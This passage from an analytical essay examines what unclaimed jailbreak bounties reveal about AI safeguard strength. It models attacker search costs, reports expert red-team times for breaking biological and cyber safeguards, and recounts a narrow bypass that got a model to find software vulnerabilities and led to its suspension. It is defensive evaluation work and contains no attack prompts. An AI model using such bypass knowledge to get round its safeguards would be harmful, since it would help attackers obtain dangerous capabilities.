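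At $150 an hour, $50,000 pays for about 333 hours of work. A researcher has a financial reason to spend that long only if she is certain to succeed and has no rivals. With a 20% chance of being paid, she can justify 67 hours. In the earlier race between ten equal entrants, each had a 3% chance of winning, so each could justify ten hours, or 100 hours among them.

An attacker with $1 million can buy about 6,667 hours of work at the same rate, enough to employ five people full time for more than eight months. The attacker can also use a jailbreak that someone else found first, as long as the developer hasn't fixed it.

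A simple model shows how little the entrants' failure reveals about him. Assume that every hour of searching has the same small chance of success, whoever does it. If finding a jailbreak takes T hours on average, the chance that a search of H hours finds nothing is

chance of finding nothing = e^(−H/T)

where e is about 2.718.

| Average hours to find a jailbreak | Ten entrants find nothing in 100 hours | Attacker with $50,000 succeeds | Attacker with $1 million succeeds |
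|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 37% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 6% |

An unclaimed reward is likely in every row but the first, and wouldn't be very surprising even there. It therefore does little to distinguish a safeguard that the richer attacker would almost certainly defeat from one that would probably stop him. It isn't much better evidence about the attacker with $50,000, who can search more than three times as long as the ten entrants combined.

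Longer searches are more informative, but the evidence builds slowly. In this model, when a search finds nothing, we can be 95% confident that the average time needed to succeed is more than about a third of the hours spent. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would put the average above roughly 1,580 hours. If the average were 1,580 hours, an attacker who spent 6,667 hours would still have a more than 98% chance of success.

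To show with the same confidence that he had at most a 5% chance, researchers would have to search for about 390,000 hours and find nothing. At $150 an hour, that would cost $58 million.

Real searches are less regular than this. Researchers use up the obvious ideas first, so later hours may be less productive. But an attacker might make each hour more productive by hiring better people or building tools.

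Ozment argues that a rational criminal would rather collect the reward than risk prosecution for the same money. But someone who wants to cause mass casualties isn't after money, so no reward would persuade him to report a jailbreak he could use.

### Four explanations for an unclaimed reward

A reward may go unclaimed because no jailbreak exists, because finding one costs more than the reward, because the people able to find one did not enter, or because someone found one and did not report it. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what will happen if the developer offers more money.

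| Why nobody has claimed the reward | Likely effect of a much larger reward |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak exists | Still no valid claim |
| Finding one costs more than the reward | A claim after more searching |
| Able people did not enter | A claim if pay kept them away, but not if the entry rules did |
| Someone found one and kept it | Possibly an immediate claim |

There is little evidence that any leading model is free of jailbreaks. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Anthropic also expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks of its current safeguards.

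It is easier to show that some models cost more to break than others. FAR.AI estimated these costs from its leaderboard tests, which combined publicly known techniques. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the tests.

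The $14,200 figure applies only to FAR.AI's method, and other attackers might spend less. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, whereas $14,200 would pay for almost 95 hours of work at $150 an hour. The two teams may have tested different versions of the safeguards. Even if they tested the same version, both results could be right, because AISI's experts were free to develop new methods.

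A lack of capable entrants is a plausible explanation whenever a bounty is narrow, secret or uncertain to pay.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that someone found a jailbreak and did not report it. Ozment expects finders not to report flaws to a company when they would rather exploit them or can sell them for more elsewhere. A researcher may also hold back a jailbreak because she expects the reward to rise. In all these cases, the developer receives no claims, just as it would if its safeguards had no weakness.

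### The suspension of Fable 5

In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. An external bounty also failed to produce one in more than 1,000 hours, as Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*.

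Amazon's researchers then found the narrower bypass that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning.

On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

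Anthropic disputed from the start that the bypass was important. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, developers would have to stop almost all new releases.

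Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders need a model to answer.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said no other model was as capable as Mythos, which may explain why officials were less tolerant of a small failure.

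Anthropic has the better case on the technical question, although much of the public evidence comes from its own tests and from a reviewer it chose. Government researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* also relays a Semafor report that US officials thought a group linked to China might already have used the method. It is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion, said that officials had never raised it with the company, and noted that it blocks access from China. If the officials were right, someone had found the jailbreak and not reported it, and an unclaimed bounty would not have revealed that.

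A bounty for universal jailbreaks would have paid nothing for Amazon's bypass. That limit was reasonable, since Anthropic had never claimed that its safeguards would stop every narrow bypass, and paying for all of them could be very expensive. But it also meant that the failure to find a universal jailbreak gave no warning of the kind of bypass that took the model off the market.

A developer could pay for narrow jailbreaks when a single output is dangerous enough. Anthropic's draft severity scale already lets graders raise a rating for that reason. But by Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass still would not have qualified.

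A payment also might not have prevented the suspension. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic before they reached the government, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. If so, Anthropic already had the information that a bounty would have bought. A faster fix, or an agreement with the government about which findings justify a suspension, might have helped more.

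The case also shows how far a developer's possible loss can exceed the rewards it offers. If the suspension cost Anthropic $20 million, an invented figure, that is 400 times a $50,000 reward. Extra testing that reduced the chance of such a suspension by one percentage point would then be worth $200,000 to the company. But an unclaimed $50,000 reward shows, at best, what researchers could do for $50,000, however much the developer could lose.

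### What paid experts have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its salaried testers needed to break the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

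The subject makes a large difference. Davies reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

In spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a jailbreak took about the same time for OpenAI's newest chatbot in May.

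| Safeguard tested | Expert time | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology, earlier model | 10 minutes | $25 |
| Biology, model released six months later | over 7 hours | over $1,050 |
| Cyber, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | $900 |

OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 around the same time. The bounty and AISI's test are not directly comparable, because the bounty covered a different subject and had its own criterion for success. AISI's times also exclude the years its experts had spent learning the work and any tools they had already built. A bounty hunter starting from nothing would need much more time.

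Even so, expert tests can show when an unclaimed reward is misleading. Suppose AISI broke a safeguard in seven hours while a $50,000 reward for exactly the same result went unclaimed. Breaking the safeguard would then cost at least one team close to $1,000, so $50,000 couldn't be a lower bound on the cost. The most likely explanation would be that people with similar skills hadn't entered the bounty.

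Expert results go out of date too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's test, but AISI couldn't verify the result. A small team may also keep using the methods it knows, while a bounty can attract someone with an idea the team would never have tried.

### Learning more about stronger attackers

A developer could raise its reward on a published schedule until someone claims it. OpenAI took one such step when it doubled its reward. To go from $50,000 to $1 million in 90 days, the reward would have to rise by about $10,600 a day. A researcher who already had a jailbreak when the reward reached $150,000 would expect to gain by waiting another day if she thought the chance of a rival claiming it in that time was below about 6.6%.

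While she waits, an attacker could find and use the same jailbreak. Ozment relies on competition to limit the delay, but acknowledges that this may not work if researchers rarely find the same flaws. Someone who loses one round can keep her flaw secret and wait for the reward to climb again. A rising reward is therefore safer before a model's release, when the public can't yet use it. After release, a high fixed reward gives people less reason to delay reporting.

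Researchers also need to believe that the reward will keep rising. Ozment worries that a company could reset a reward that had become too expensive by secretly arranging for someone to report a planted flaw. He recommends that a trusted third party judge the reports and hold the prize money, and that the company commit to a minimum period or a minimum total payout. These protections would be especially useful in jailbreak bounties because the judging is often secret.

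Guaranteed fees avoid much of this uncertainty. A developer could pay ten experts $150 an hour for 100 hours each, or $150,000 in total, and offer a $50,000 bonus for a universal jailbreak. If the experts found nothing in those 1,000 hours, the average time needed would be above about 330 hours, with 95% confidence, under the model behind the earlier table. Without fees, the same $50,000 would cost the developer very little if unclaimed, but it gave ten entrants reason to search for only 100 hours in total.

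The bonus encourages the experts to keep trying, but this incentive weakens as the safeguard gets stronger. If a jailbreak takes 333 hours on average, each hour of searching adds about $150 to an expert's expected bonus, provided that nobody else finds one first. If it takes 5,000 hours, each hour adds only $10. The developer would then depend mainly on the experts' professionalism and on records of what they had tried.

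Even this programme couldn't show that an attacker with $1 million to spend would fail, because its 1,000 hours are less than a sixth of what that attacker could buy. But the developer would still know how much skilled work went into the testing, which an unclaimed reward alone doesn't show.

Publishing the number of entrants and the hours they worked would let outsiders judge too. But Ozment advises companies to keep the exact number of testers private, because a group that knows it has no competition can agree to hold back reports until the reward rises. He would allow an approximate figure when there are few testers, to encourage others to join. A developer could follow that advice during a round and publish exact totals after it closes, when testers can no longer manipulate the reward.

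Hours spent attacking a safeguard are a poor measure of its strength if the participants lack the necessary skill. A developer could test their skill by giving them an older safeguard that experts had already broken, without telling them how. If they spent 1,000 hours on it and couldn't find a jailbreak that AISI had found in seven, their failure to break the new safeguard would be little evidence that a stronger attacker would fail too.
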